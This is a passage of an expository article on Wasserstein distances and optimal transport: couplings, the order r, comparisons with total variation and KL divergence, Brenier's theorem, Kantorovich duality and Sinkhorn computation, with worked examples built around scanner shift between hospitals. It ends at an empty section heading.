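# Wasserstein distances and optimal couplings in robust statistics and machine learning

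## What a Wasserstein distance measures

A Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It treats each distribution as a pile of mass and, in its simplest version, equals the smallest average distance the mass must travel to turn one pile into the other. The idea belongs to optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began in the eighteenth century with a problem about moving earth. Data often arrive slightly altered, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers now use Wasserstein distances to state how much alteration an estimator or a trained model has to withstand.

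Hospitals, for example, digitise tissue slides with scanners from different makers, which give the same tissue different colours, contrast and texture. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) put 48 stained slides through five scanners and cut ten matching regions out of each slide, which gave them 480 tissue samples with five images each. They trained a model to mark out cancer using data from two of the five scanners, then compared its output on different scans of the same tissue. The Dice score, an overlap measure on which 100 means perfect agreement, averaged 84.9 over the ten pairs of scanners and was 80.0 for the worst pair. Scanner differences also affect large pretrained models, and *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a way to correct the shifts they cause in the numerical summaries these models compute from an image.

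Suppose hospitals A and B each own one of these scanners. To measure how far apart their data are, we compare two probability distributions, P for hospital A and Q for hospital B. Each distribution spreads a total mass of 1 over the images that its hospital might produce. Nobody observes P or Q directly, but hospital A has n images, and the usual approximation to P is the empirical distribution, which gives each of those images a mass of 1/n.

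### Couplings and ground costs

We can compare P with Q by matching the mass of one with the mass of the other. A coupling is a joint distribution of two random variables, X and Y, in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. The pairing in the scanner dataset gives a coupling in which X is the scanner A image of a randomly chosen tissue sample and Y is the scanner B image of the same sample. Many other couplings exist, including one that draws X and Y independently.

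A small invented case makes this concrete. Reduce every image to a brightness reading that can only be 0, 1 or 3. At hospital A these readings have masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and at hospital B they have masses 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Here is one coupling, with each cell holding the mass that goes from a reading at A to a reading at B:

| From A \ to B | 0 | 1 | 3 | Total at A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
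| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total at B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

Any table of non-negative numbers with these row and column totals is a coupling. This one moves 0.2 of the mass from 0 to 1 and another 0.2 from 1 to 3. Another coupling moves 0.2 of the mass directly from 0 to 3 and leaves the rest in place.

Which table has the lower total cost depends on the ground cost, the cost of moving a unit of mass from one point to another. If the ground cost is the distance moved, the relay and direct tables have the same total cost. If it is the squared distance, the relay has the lower total cost because long moves are penalized more heavily.

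| Coupling | Average distance | Average squared distance | Share of mass that moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relay | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Direct | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Independent | 1.38 | 3.30 | 0.68 |

No coupling gets the average distance below 0.6, because the average distance moved is always at least the gap between the average readings, which are 0.9 at hospital A and 1.5 at hospital B. In general, finding the table with the lowest total cost is a linear programme (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020, *Distributionally Robust Learning*). The unknowns are the masses in the cells (nine here), the constraints fix the row and column totals, and the quantity to minimise is the sum of mass times cost over all cells.

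### The definition and its names

Fix a norm ‖·‖, meaning a way of measuring the length of a difference between two data points, and an order r of at least 1. The Wasserstein-r distance is

W_r(P, Q) = ( min E‖X − Y‖ʳ )^(1/r),

where E denotes the expected value and the minimum runs over all couplings (X, Y) of P and Q. The ground cost is the distance to the power r. An optimal coupling is one that attains the minimum, and under mild conditions at least one exists. In the brightness example W_1 is 0.6 and W_2 is the square root of 1.0, which is 1.

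Taking the root at the end returns the result to the units of the data and makes W_r a distance in the strict sense. W_r is symmetric, it is zero only when P = Q, and the distance from P to Q is never greater than the distance from P to a third distribution plus the distance from there to Q. Squared distances without the root do not satisfy this last condition. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

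The order can also be infinite. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, describes W_∞ as the smallest possible worst-case displacement over all couplings, where a coupling's worst-case displacement is the longest distance it moves any mass.

The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781, asking how to move a pile of earth into a pit of the same volume with the least effort. In his version, each grain had a single destination. In the early 1940s, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed mass from one source to go to several destinations, as in the table above. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, connect Kantorovich's version to the practical problem of allocating resources.

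According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Wasserstein metric*, Leonid Vasershtein used the order-1 distance in 1969, Roland Dobrushin named it after him in 1970, and English-language writers settled on the spelling "Wasserstein". The statistician Corrado Gini had already defined a version for discrete data on the line in 1914. Computer scientists call the distance the "earth mover's distance", and statisticians often call it the "Mallows distance", after Colin Mallows, who used order 2 in 1972. The name "Kantorovich–Rubinstein" usually refers to order 1. Cédric Villani, in a note reproduced in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021), calls the standard name "very questionable", partly because Vasershtein was interested only in order 1.

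### What the order r does

The order r sets how heavily long moves count relative to short ones. Suppose hospital A always reads 0. In a "rare and far" change, hospital B reads 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the other 1%. In a "common and near" change, hospital B always reads 1. Each change has only one coupling, because all the mass starts from a single point. For "rare and far", the average cost is 0.01 × 100ʳ, so the distance is its r-th root, 0.01^(1/r) × 100.

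| Change | TV | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare and far: 1% of the mass moves 100 units | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Common and near: all the mass moves 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The TV column shows the total variation distance, which is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that X and Y differ. It measures how much mass must move, but not how far.

W_1 gives the two changes the same score. A higher order raises the score of the rare, far move and leaves that of the common, near move unchanged. If W_r may not exceed 1, then 1% of the mass, starting from a single point, can move 100 units when r = 1, 10 units when r = 2, and only 1 unit when r = ∞. A guarantee that a model works for every distribution within W_1 distance 1 is therefore much stronger than the same guarantee for W_2.

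Rare, distant outliers are a special case of Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, in which a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution R and the observed data follow (1 − ε)P + εR. The total variation distance from P is then at most ε, because a coupling can keep the clean value with probability 1 − ε and replace it otherwise. The Wasserstein distance from P can be arbitrarily large. If P is a point mass and the outliers all lie at distance D from it, then W_r equals ε^(1/r) × D. Under Wasserstein contamination, by contrast, every observation may shift, but the average r-th power of the distance moved is bounded.

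The growth from left to right in the table reflects a general inequality, W_r ≤ W_s whenever r ≤ s. For any coupling, the r-th root of the average r-th power of ‖X − Y‖ cannot fall as r rises, by Jensen's inequality. An optimal coupling for order s therefore gives a value of at most W_s at order r, and W_r is the smallest such value over all couplings.

A bound in the other direction, on W_s in terms of W_r for r < s, needs bounded data. If no two possible outcomes lie more than Δ apart, then a move of length z satisfies zˢ ≤ zʳ × Δ^(s−r), and so W_sˢ ≤ W_rʳ × Δ^(s−r), an inequality that Panaretos and Zemel also list. The two sides are equal in "Rare and far", where Δ = 100 and W_1 = 1, so W_2² = 1 × 100 and W_2 = 10. On unbounded data no such bound holds, and W_2 can be very large even when W_1 is small.

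### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Total variation is the minimum transport cost between P and Q when the ground cost is 0 for mass that stays in place and 1 for mass that moves any distance. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio p/q, where p and q are the densities of the two distributions. It is central to likelihood-based statistics. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite whenever P puts mass on a set where Q has none.

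Total variation (TV) and KL divergence depend on how much the distributions overlap, not on how far apart they are. If hospital A's readings are always 0 and hospital B's are always 0.001, TV is 1, its maximum, and KL is infinite. If B's readings are always 1,000 instead, TV and KL stay the same, while W_r increases from 0.001 to 1,000.

Point masses are an extreme case. In a smoother example, the readings at each hospital follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and hospital B's mean is 1 unit higher.

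| σ | TV | KL | W_r, any r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999994 | 50 | 1 |

The scanner shift is the same in all three rows, but the hospitals become easier to tell apart from top to bottom. Given one reading that is equally likely to come from either hospital, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 52% in the top row, 69% in the middle one and almost 100% in the bottom one. TV and KL are therefore good measures of how easily the hospitals can be told apart, but poor measures of how much a small change in the machine has altered the data, at least when the data vary little around their typical values.

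The difference is clear for empirical distributions. Two collections of images with no image in common are at TV distance 1, even if both came from the same scanner. Chen and Paschalidis point out that every distribution within some finite KL divergence of the empirical distribution puts all its mass on the observed data points, so a model trained to be robust over that set is protected only against reweightings of the observed images. A set defined by a Wasserstein distance also includes distributions that put mass on nearby images outside the data.

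Panaretos and Zemel bound W_1 and TV in terms of each other. If Δ is the largest distance between outcomes, then W_1 ≤ Δ × TV, and if the outcomes are discrete with smallest gap g, then TV ≤ W_1/g. In the brightness example, Δ is 3, g is 1, TV is 0.2 (attained by the direct coupling) and W_1 is 0.6, which equals the upper bound. Without a bound on the data, TV can go to zero while W_1 does not. For example, put mass 1/k at the reading k and the rest at 0. As k grows, the TV distance from "always 0" goes to zero, but W_1 stays at 1 and W_2, which equals √k, grows without limit. This agrees with a general result in Panaretos and Zemel that W_r goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly and their r-th absolute moments also converge.

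### The formula on the line

For data that are single numbers, nobody has to search over couplings. Write F⁻¹(u) for the quantile function of P, the smallest value with at least a share u of the mass at or below it, and G⁻¹(u) for that of Q. Then

W_r(P, Q) = ( ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|ʳ du )^(1/r).

The optimal matching pairs each quantile of one distribution with the same quantile of the other, so the median goes to the median. For two samples of the same size, this means sorting both and pairing them by rank.

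Take four tissue samples that both hospitals have scanned, again with invented readings.

| Tissue sample | Scanner A | Scanner B | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 31 | 1 |

In sorted order, scanner A's readings are 10, 12, 20 and 30, and scanner B's are 9, 14, 22 and 31. The gaps between readings of the same rank are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so W_1 is 6/4 = 1.5, W_2 is √(10/4) ≈ 1.58, and W_∞ is 2.

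The tissue samples' actual shifts are larger, with a mean of 2.5, a root mean square of 2.74 and a maximum of 4. The true pairing is one of many couplings, and the Wasserstein distance uses the one that makes the shifts smallest, which here matches sample 1 on scanner A with sample 2 on scanner B. If a scanner only swapped the readings of two samples, the distribution would not change and the distance would be zero. A Wasserstein distance between two datasets is therefore a lower bound on the average change in individual items, and it can be far below the actual average.

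Ryu and colleagues found a related problem with real image patches from five scanners. When they plotted all the patches together without regard to pairing, the scanners overlapped substantially, which could suggest that the machines hardly differed. When they compared each patch with its counterpart from one reference scanner, the scanners separated cleanly in the feature space of a standard image network. They did not compute Wasserstein distances, but these distances have the same limitation, because any comparison of the separate distributions discards the pairing.

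For r = 1, the formula can also be written as the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the share of mass at or below each value. In the earlier example with readings 0, 1 and 3, the functions equal 0.5 and 0.3 between 0 and 1, and 0.8 and 0.6 between 1 and 3. The gap is 0.2 over a length of 3, so the area is 0.6, as before.

Normal distributions on the line have an even shorter formula at order 2: W_2² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where the m's are the means and the σ's the standard deviations. If hospital A's readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and hospital B's have mean 3 and standard deviation 5, then W_2 = √(9 + 16) = 5. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for image generators, uses a version of this formula for many dimensions. It fits one normal distribution to features of real images and another to features of generated ones. Wu notes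 that this score reflects only means and covariances, so different sets of images can receive the same value. Outside special families like the normal distributions, data with several coordinates have no comparable shortcut, because points in a plane have no single natural order to sort by.

### What the number depends on

A Wasserstein distance has the same units as the data. Multiplying every reading by 10 multiplies W_r by 10 but leaves TV and KL unchanged. Adding the same constant to both datasets changes none of them. A statement such as "the scanners are 1.5 apart" is therefore meaningless without the scale. When the data mix quantities in different units, such as age in years and blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, the scale chosen for each one determines how much its differences contribute to the distance. Chen and Paschalidis assume standardised predictors (mean subtracted,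 then divided by the standard deviation) before they choose a cost. This is a sensible default, but it is still a choice of scale. Labels and text need more thought, because there is no built-in distance between two categories or two sentences.

The norm matters just as much, especially in high dimension. The patches in the scanner dataset measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with three colour channels, so each patch has d = 3,145,728 numbers. Suppose scanner B returns every one of those numbers exactly 1 level higher than scanner A does, a barely visible brightening. For every order r, the Wasserstein distance is then 1 under the ℓ_∞ norm, which takes the largest absolute entry of a difference. Under the ordinary Euclidean norm it is √d, about 1,774. Under the ℓ_1 norm, which adds up the absolute entries, it is 3,145,728.

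The distance W_r is finite if both distributions have finite r-th moments, meaning that the expected value of ‖X‖ʳ is finite for each. With heavy tails, this condition can hold at one order and fail at a higher one. For example, suppose a quantity exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) for every t above 1. Its mean is 3, so its W_1 distance from a point mass at 0 is 3, but its second moment is infinite, and so is its W_2 distance from that point mass. The distance can also be finite when the moments are not. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, yet two copies of it shifted one unit apart are at W_r distance 1 for every r, because sliding one onto the other moves all the mass by exactly one unit.

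## Optimal couplings and Brenier's theorem

The definition of W_r takes a minimum over couplings, which assumes that some coupling attains the lowest cost, and one almost always does. A separate and harder question is whether that coupling sends each point to a single destination, so that a transport map describes it. Yann Brenier answered this for r = 2 in papers of 1987 and 1991. Statistics papers sometimes also credit him with the existence of an optimal coupling, but that result is older and more general, since it holds for every r and needs no density.

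### Why an optimal coupling exists

*Statistical optimal transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives the full compactness argument that an optimal coupling exists. This needs proof because a function may have no lowest value. For example, 1/x gets arbitrarily close to 0 over the positive numbers but never equals it.

Some sequence of couplings of P and Q has average costs that approach the lowest possible value. P and Q each have all but an arbitrarily small fraction of their mass in some bounded region, so a single bounded region does the same for every coupling. By Prokhorov's theorem, a subsequence then converges to a joint distribution. This limit has marginals P and Q, so it is a coupling. Because the ground cost ‖x − y‖ʳ is continuous and nonnegative, the limit's average cost is at most the lowest possible value, so the limit is an optimal coupling.

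The argument also works when the cost is only lower semicontinuous, meaning that it may drop suddenly at a point but not jump up there. The 0-or-1 cost behind total variation meets this condition, so it also has an optimal coupling. Letrouit, in *Quantitative stability in optimal transport*, states the result for any non-negative lower semicontinuous cost on a very broad class of spaces. Existence does not require finite r-th moments. Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*, quote Villani's remark that the result "has probably been known since time immemorial".

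An optimal transport map may not exist, because a sequence of maps can converge to a coupling that is not a map. Suppose P spreads its mass evenly over the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) in the plane, and Q spreads half its mass evenly over a copy of that segment shifted one unit left and half over a copy shifted one unit right. For r = 2, the optimal coupling splits the mass at every point in two and moves each half one unit sideways, at an average squared distance of 1. A map cannot split the mass at a point, but it can cut the segment into N equal pieces, send the lower half of each piece left and the upper half right, and stretch each half to twice its length. The average squared distance is then 1 + 1/(12N²), or 1.0008 for N = 10. This approaches 1 as N grows, but no map attains 1.

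### What Brenier's theorem adds

Brenier's theorem covers the case r = 2 with the Euclidean norm. Suppose that P and Q have finite second moments and that P has a density, which means that P gives probability zero to every set of zero volume. Then there is exactly one optimal coupling, and it has the form Y = T(X), where the transport map T is the gradient of a convex function φ. T is the only gradient of a convex function that sends P to Q, up to changes on a set of probability zero. On the line, the gradient of a convex function is a non-decreasing function, so the theorem generalises the rule of matching quantiles.

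Because of this uniqueness, anyone who finds a convex function whose gradient sends P to Q has found the optimal coupling. The theorem also determines when a Wasserstein distance equals the true change in the data, which the previous section showed it can understate. Suppose scanner B multiplies each feature of an image by a positive factor and adds a constant. This map is the gradient of a convex function, so the optimal coupling for r = 2 matches every image with its real counterpart, and W_2 equals the actual root-mean-square change. If scanner B swaps two colour channels instead, the map is not the gradient of a convex function, and W_2 is strictly smaller than the actual change.

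Biologists sometimes have to assume that a coupling is optimal because they cannot observe it. Chewi and colleagues give the example of single-cell genomics, where sequencing usually destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell at two times. If the cells drift only briefly and the drift follows the gradient of a potential function, it is reasonable to model the missing pairing as an optimal coupling.

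McCann (1995), in *Existence and uniqueness of monotone measure-preserving maps*, recounts that Knott and Smith, and separately Dowson and Landau, had found parts of the theorem in the early 1980s. He also notes that Brenier's proof required P to be supported on a bounded, smooth, connected region with a density bounded away from zero and infinity. McCann removed the moment conditions, showing that if P gives no mass to sets of dimension d − 1 or lower, a unique gradient of a convex function sends P to Q even when every coupling has infinite cost. Optimality is then meaningless, but the map still gives a canonical way to match the two distributions.

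### Crossing pairs and cyclical monotonicity

The proof starts from what happens when two matched pairs cross. Let hospital A have readings 0 and 1 and hospital B have readings 2 and 3. Matching 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 costs 9 + 1 = 10 in squared distance, while the uncrossed matching costs 4 + 4 = 8. In any dimension, swapping the destinations of two pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) changes the total squared distance by

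2⟨x₁ − x₂, y₁ − y₂⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. In the example this is 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2. If no swap lowers the cost, this quantity is non-negative for every two pairs.

On the line, a matching is optimal if swapping any two destinations never lowers the total squared distance, but in the plane this test is not enough. Suppose three points lie on a circle of radius 1 at angles 0°, 120° and 240°, and each is matched with the destination 80° further round. The total squared distance is 4.96, and swapping any two destinations raises it to 6.00, so the matching passes the test. But if each point instead takes the destination of the point before it, every point moves through only 40° and the total falls to 1.40.

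Cyclical monotonicity rules out improvements of every length. A set of matched pairs has this property if, for any finite selection (x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k) from it,

Σ ‖x_i − y_i‖² ≤ Σ ‖x_{i+1} − y_i‖², with x_{k+1} = x₁.

The matched pairs of every optimal coupling for r = 2 are cyclically monotone. If some cycle of pairs violated the inequality, we could take the same small amount of mass from a small neighbourhood of each pair and rematch it along the cycle. This would lower the cost without changing P or Q, contradicting optimality. Conversely, if P and Q have finite second moments, any coupling whose matched pairs are cyclically monotone is optimal. For other ground costs, the definition replaces the squared distance with the cost, and some methods for training robust neural networks enforce this condition directly.

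### From matched pairs to a convex function

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar proved that a set of pairs (x, y) is cyclically monotone exactly when some convex function φ has y as a subgradient at x for every pair in the set. If such a φ exists, it lies above its tangents, so φ(x_{i+1}) ≥ φ(x_i) + ⟨y_i, x_{i+1} − x_i⟩, and adding these inequalities around a cycle gives cyclical monotonicity.

For the other direction, fix one matched pair (x₀, y₀) and define

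φ(x) = sup { ⟨y₀, x₁ − x₀⟩ + ⟨y₁, x₂ − x₁⟩ + … + ⟨y_m, x − x_m⟩ },

where the supremum runs over all finite chains of matched pairs. Each chain contributes a function of x whose graph is flat, and a supremum of such functions is convex. Cyclical monotonicity ensures that no chain returning to x₀ has a positive sum, so φ(x₀) = 0 and φ is not infinite everywhere. Adding a matched pair (x, y) to the end of a chain shows that φ(z) ≥ φ(x) + ⟨y, z − x⟩ for all z, so y is a slope of φ at x.

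A convex function can have several slopes at a point only if it has a kink there, as |x| does at 0, where every slope between −1 and 1 fits. Kinks fill a set of zero volume, so if P has a density they have probability zero. Almost every x then has one slope, ∇φ(x), and hence one possible destination. In the segment example, the mass can split because all of P lies on a vertical line where the convex function has a kink.

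The optimal map is unique. If maps T₁ and T₂ both give optimal couplings, the equal mixture of those couplings is also optimal, so by the argument above it sends each point to a single destination. T₁ and T₂ must therefore agree almost everywhere.

### The map between two normal distributions

Let P be normal with mean m₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and Q normal with mean m₂ and covariance matrix Σ₂, both matrices invertible. A linear map with a shift, T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), turns a normal distribution into another normal distribution, here with mean m₂ and covariance AΣ₁Aᵀ. It is the gradient of a convex function if A is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. It therefore suffices to find such an A with AΣ₁A = Σ₂. Multiplying this equation by Σ₁^(1/2) on both sides gives

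(Σ₁^(1/2) A Σ₁^(1/2))² = Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2),

and taking the square root yields

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

By Brenier's theorem this T is the optimal map. The average of ‖X − T(X)‖² then gives the closed formula

W_2² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) ),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

Suppose two image features have mean zero at both hospitals. Their covariance matrix Σ₁ at hospital A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 4), and their covariance matrix Σ₂ at hospital B has rows (8, 10) and (10, 17). The formula for the matrix A gives rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The traces of Σ₁ and Σ₂ are 5 and 25, and the trace of the square root is 10, so W_2² = 5 + 25 − 2 · 10 = 10 and W_2 ≈ 3.16.

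A more obvious choice of matrix is Σ₂^(1/2)Σ₁^(−1/2), which also turns P into Q. In this example it is not symmetric, so the map it defines is not the gradient of any function, and the average squared distance is 10.27 instead of 10. Chewi and colleagues use this coupling to give a simple upper bound on W_2, which is exact when the two covariance matrices commute, as when both are diagonal.

In one dimension the matrices are numbers, which commute, so the formula reduces to the one-dimensional version given earlier, and the map is T(x) = m₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(x − m₁). For the earlier pair with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 5, the map is T(x) = 3 + 5x. It sends a reading of 1 at hospital A to 8 at hospital B, and both readings are one standard deviation above their hospital's mean.

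Chewi and colleagues note that the formula also gives a lower bound on the squared W_2 distance between any two distributions with these means and covariances, normal or not. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which applies the formula to image features, is therefore never larger than the squared W_2 distance between the feature distributions.

### Kantorovich duality

To show that a coupling is optimal without trying all the others, we need a lower bound on the cost of every coupling. Kantorovich found one that is always sharp. Choose a price f(x) for loading a unit of mass at x and a price g(y) for unloading it at y, and never let the two prices together exceed the cost of the journey:

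f(x) + g(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖ʳ for all x and y.

For any coupling, we then have E f(X) + E g(Y) ≤ E‖X − Y‖ʳ. The left side depends only on P and Q, so it is a lower bound on W_rʳ. By Kantorovich duality, the best such bound equals W_rʳ.

In the brightness example, where the masses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at hospital A and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 at hospital B, take these prices for r = 2:

| Reading | f (loading at A) | g (unloading at B) |
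| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −5 | 5 |

The loading and unloading prices add up to at most the squared distance in all nine combinations. For loading at 1 and unloading at 3, for example, the sum is −1 + 5 = 4, which equals the squared distance. The prices therefore give a lower bound of (−0.3 − 1.0) + (0.3 + 2.0) = 1.0 on the cost of any coupling. The relay coupling costs 1.0, so it is optimal. The prices add up to the squared distance in every cell that the relay coupling uses. In general, a coupling is optimal if some admissible prices add up to the cost wherever it moves mass.

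For r = 2, the dual potentials come from the convex function φ in Brenier's theorem. Set f(x) = ‖x‖² − 2φ(x) and g(y) = ‖y‖² − 2φ*(y), where φ*(y) is the largest value of ⟨x, y⟩ − φ(x) over all x. The dual constraint f(x) + g(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖² then becomes φ(x) + φ*(y) ≥ ⟨x, y⟩, which holds by the definition of φ*, with equality when y = ∇φ(x). The gradient of a convex function is therefore always an optimal map.

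For r = 1 one function is enough. Given f, the highest unloading price that respects the limit is the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − f(x) over all x. As a function of y this never changes faster than the distance moved, so it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points differ by at most the distance between them. Repeating the step for f makes f 1-Lipschitz too, and then the best g is −f. The result is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula:

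W_1(P, Q) = max { E f(X) − E f(Y) : f is 1-Lipschitz }.

In the brightness example, f(x) = −x gives 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, which is W_1. By the same formula, if W_1(P, Q) ≤ ρ, then the average of any 1-Lipschitz function differs by at most ρ between P and Q, and the average of any L-Lipschitz function differs by at most Lρ. For ρ = 0.6 and a loss function with L = 2, the average loss can rise by at most 1.2.

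Machine-learning researchers also use the formula to estimate W_1 without a coupling. In the Wasserstein GAN, an image generator that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2017, one neural network represents f and learns to separate real images from generated ones. Galichon and Henry find the handling of the Lipschitz condition unsatisfactory. The preferred fix adds a penalty when the slope of the network exceeds 1, which discourages violations but does not prevent them.

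### Where Brenier's theorem stops

Duality also shows why r matters. If an optimal coupling moves mass from x to y, the dual constraint holds with equality at (x, y), so f and the transport cost to y have the same gradient at x. For r > 1, this gradient points along x − y and has length r‖x − y‖^(r−1), so it determines both the direction and the distance of the move. For r = 2, for example, it is 2(x − y). For r = 1, the gradient has length 1 whatever the distance, so it determines only the direction.

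As a result, optimal couplings for r = 1 are often not unique. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. One coupling shifts all the mass right by 0.5. Another leaves the upper half of P in place and shifts the lower half right by 1. Both have an average distance of 0.5, so both are optimal for r = 1. Only the first is optimal for r = 2, since its average squared distance is 0.25 and the second's is 0.5.

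For the other orders r above 1, Wilfrid Gangbo and McCann proved in 1996 that the optimal coupling is still unique and a map when P has a density. Chewi and colleagues note that this map need not be the gradient of a convex function. On the line, the order-preserving map is optimal for every r, but in higher dimensions the best matching can change with r. For example, suppose hospital A has two images with features (0, 0) and (4, 0), and hospital B has two images with features (0, 0) and (1, 4). Matching the identical images leaves one move of length 5, while the other matching has moves of lengths 4 and 4.12. The first matching is optimal for r = 2, where its sum of squared lengths is 25 and the other's is 33. The second is optimal for r = 4, where its sum of fourth powers is 545 and the first's is 625.

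The density condition fails whenever P has point masses. If P puts all its mass at 0 and Q puts half at −1 and half at 1, no transport map exists, because a map must send all the mass at 0 to a single point. An empirical distribution consists entirely of point masses, so the theorem never applies when P is an empirical distribution. For example, no map sends two data points of mass 1/2 onto three of mass 1/3, because that would require splitting a point's mass.

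When both samples have n points of mass 1/n, some optimal coupling is a one-to-one matching. This is because the possible couplings form a polytope whose vertices are the one-to-one matchings, and a linear cost always attains its minimum at a vertex. The optimal coupling need not be unique. In an example from Letrouit, P puts half its mass on each of two opposite corners of a square, and Q puts half on each of the other two. Both points of P are the same distance from both points of Q, so every coupling is optimal.

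The theorem does apply in the opposite direction, from a P with a density to the empirical distribution of n data points. The optimal map divides the space into n cells of probability 1/n and sends each cell to one data point. By the price rule, x goes to the data point y_j with the smallest value of ‖x − y_j‖² − g(y_j), so Galichon and Henry can reduce the problem to finding the n prices g(y_j).

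### Computing a coupling from samples

In practice P and Q are unknown, so analysts couple a sample from each instead. Letrouit gives a reason to trust the result. If the sample distributions converge to P and Q and the costs stay bounded, the optimal couplings of the samples converge, at least along a subsequence, to an optimal coupling of P and Q. How fast the sample distance approaches the true one depends heavily on the dimension.

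For two samples of n points each, finding an optimal coupling is the assignment problem of choosing the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost. The Hungarian and auction algorithms solve it exactly. Galichon and Henry report that this takes on the order of n³ operations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. The algorithms also require all n² pairwise costs, and each Euclidean distance in d dimensions takes on the order of d operations. With raw images, computing the distances is the bottleneck. For 1,000 patches from each of two scanners in the dataset of Ryu and colleagues, where d is about 3.1 million, the distances take about 3 × 10¹² operations and the matching about 10⁹.

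When the samples differ in size or the points have unequal masses, finding an optimal coupling requires solving a linear programme, commonly with the network simplex algorithm. The algorithm first fills the table of masses from the top left corner, giving each cell as much as the row and column totals allow. In the brightness example, this step already produces the relay coupling. The algorithm then computes the prices that fit the cells in use, f and g in the table above, and checks the price limit in the remaining cells. Here every cell passes, so the algorithm stops. If one had failed, the algorithm would have moved mass into that cell, rebalanced the rows and columns around a loop until another cell emptied, and checked again.

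For large samples Galichon and Henry favour an approximation that adds a penalty to the cost:

minimise E‖X − Y‖ʳ + η × KL(coupling ‖ independent coupling).

The number η > 0 sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls the solution towards the independent coupling. The solution puts mass a_i × exp(−c_ij/η) × b_j in cell (i, j), where c_ij is the cost of that cell, and only the row factors a_i and the column factors b_j are unknown. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows to the right totals, then the columns, and repeating until both have the right totals. One sweep over rows and columns takes on the order of n² operations. The method goes back to work by Deming and Stephan in 1940 and by Sinkhorn in 1964. According to Chewi and colleagues, Marco Cuturi brought optimal transport into machine learning by showing that the method computes Wasserstein distances efficiently.

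In the brightness example with r = 2, the penalty changes the coupling as follows.

| η | Average squared distance of the coupling |
| --- | --- |
| Very large (independent coupling) | 3.30 |
| 10 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 1.07 |
| Close to 0 (optimal coupling) | 1.00 |

A smaller η gives a better coupling but slower convergence. In this example, each sweep removes about 92% of the remaining error when η = 10, but only about 30% when η = 1. With η = 0.01, the factor for moving between readings 0 and 3 is exp(−900), which standard floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, so implementations for small η work with logarithms. For any positive η, every cell receives some mass, so the penalised coupling of two samples is never a one-to-one matching, and even a sample coupled with itself has a positive average cost.

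## Bounding how far a perturbed distribution lies from the clean one

Every coupling gives an upper bound on W_r, and anyone who knows how the data changed already has a coupling. They can therefore often show that the perturbed data lie within some distance ρ of the clean data without finding an optimal coupling, which takes a lot of computation.

Let X be a clean observation with distribution P, and let X′ be its perturbed version, with distribution P′. Since W_r is a minimum over all couplings,

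W_r(P, P′) ≤ ( E‖X − X′‖ʳ )^(1/r),

with equality exactly when (X, X′) is an optimal coupling. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, rely on this rule to test estimators. They write each perturbation as a recipe that turns clean data into perturbed data, check that E‖X′ − X‖² ≤ ρ², and so know that W_2 is at most ρ without solving any transport problem.

A perturbation with transport cost above ρ can still produce a distribution within ρ of P. But whenever W_r(P, P′) ≤ ρ, an optimal coupling gives a perturbation, possibly randomised, that turns P into P′ at a transport cost of at most ρ. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P therefore contains exactly the distributions that perturbations with transport cost at most ρ can produce.

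### Shifts, maps and noise

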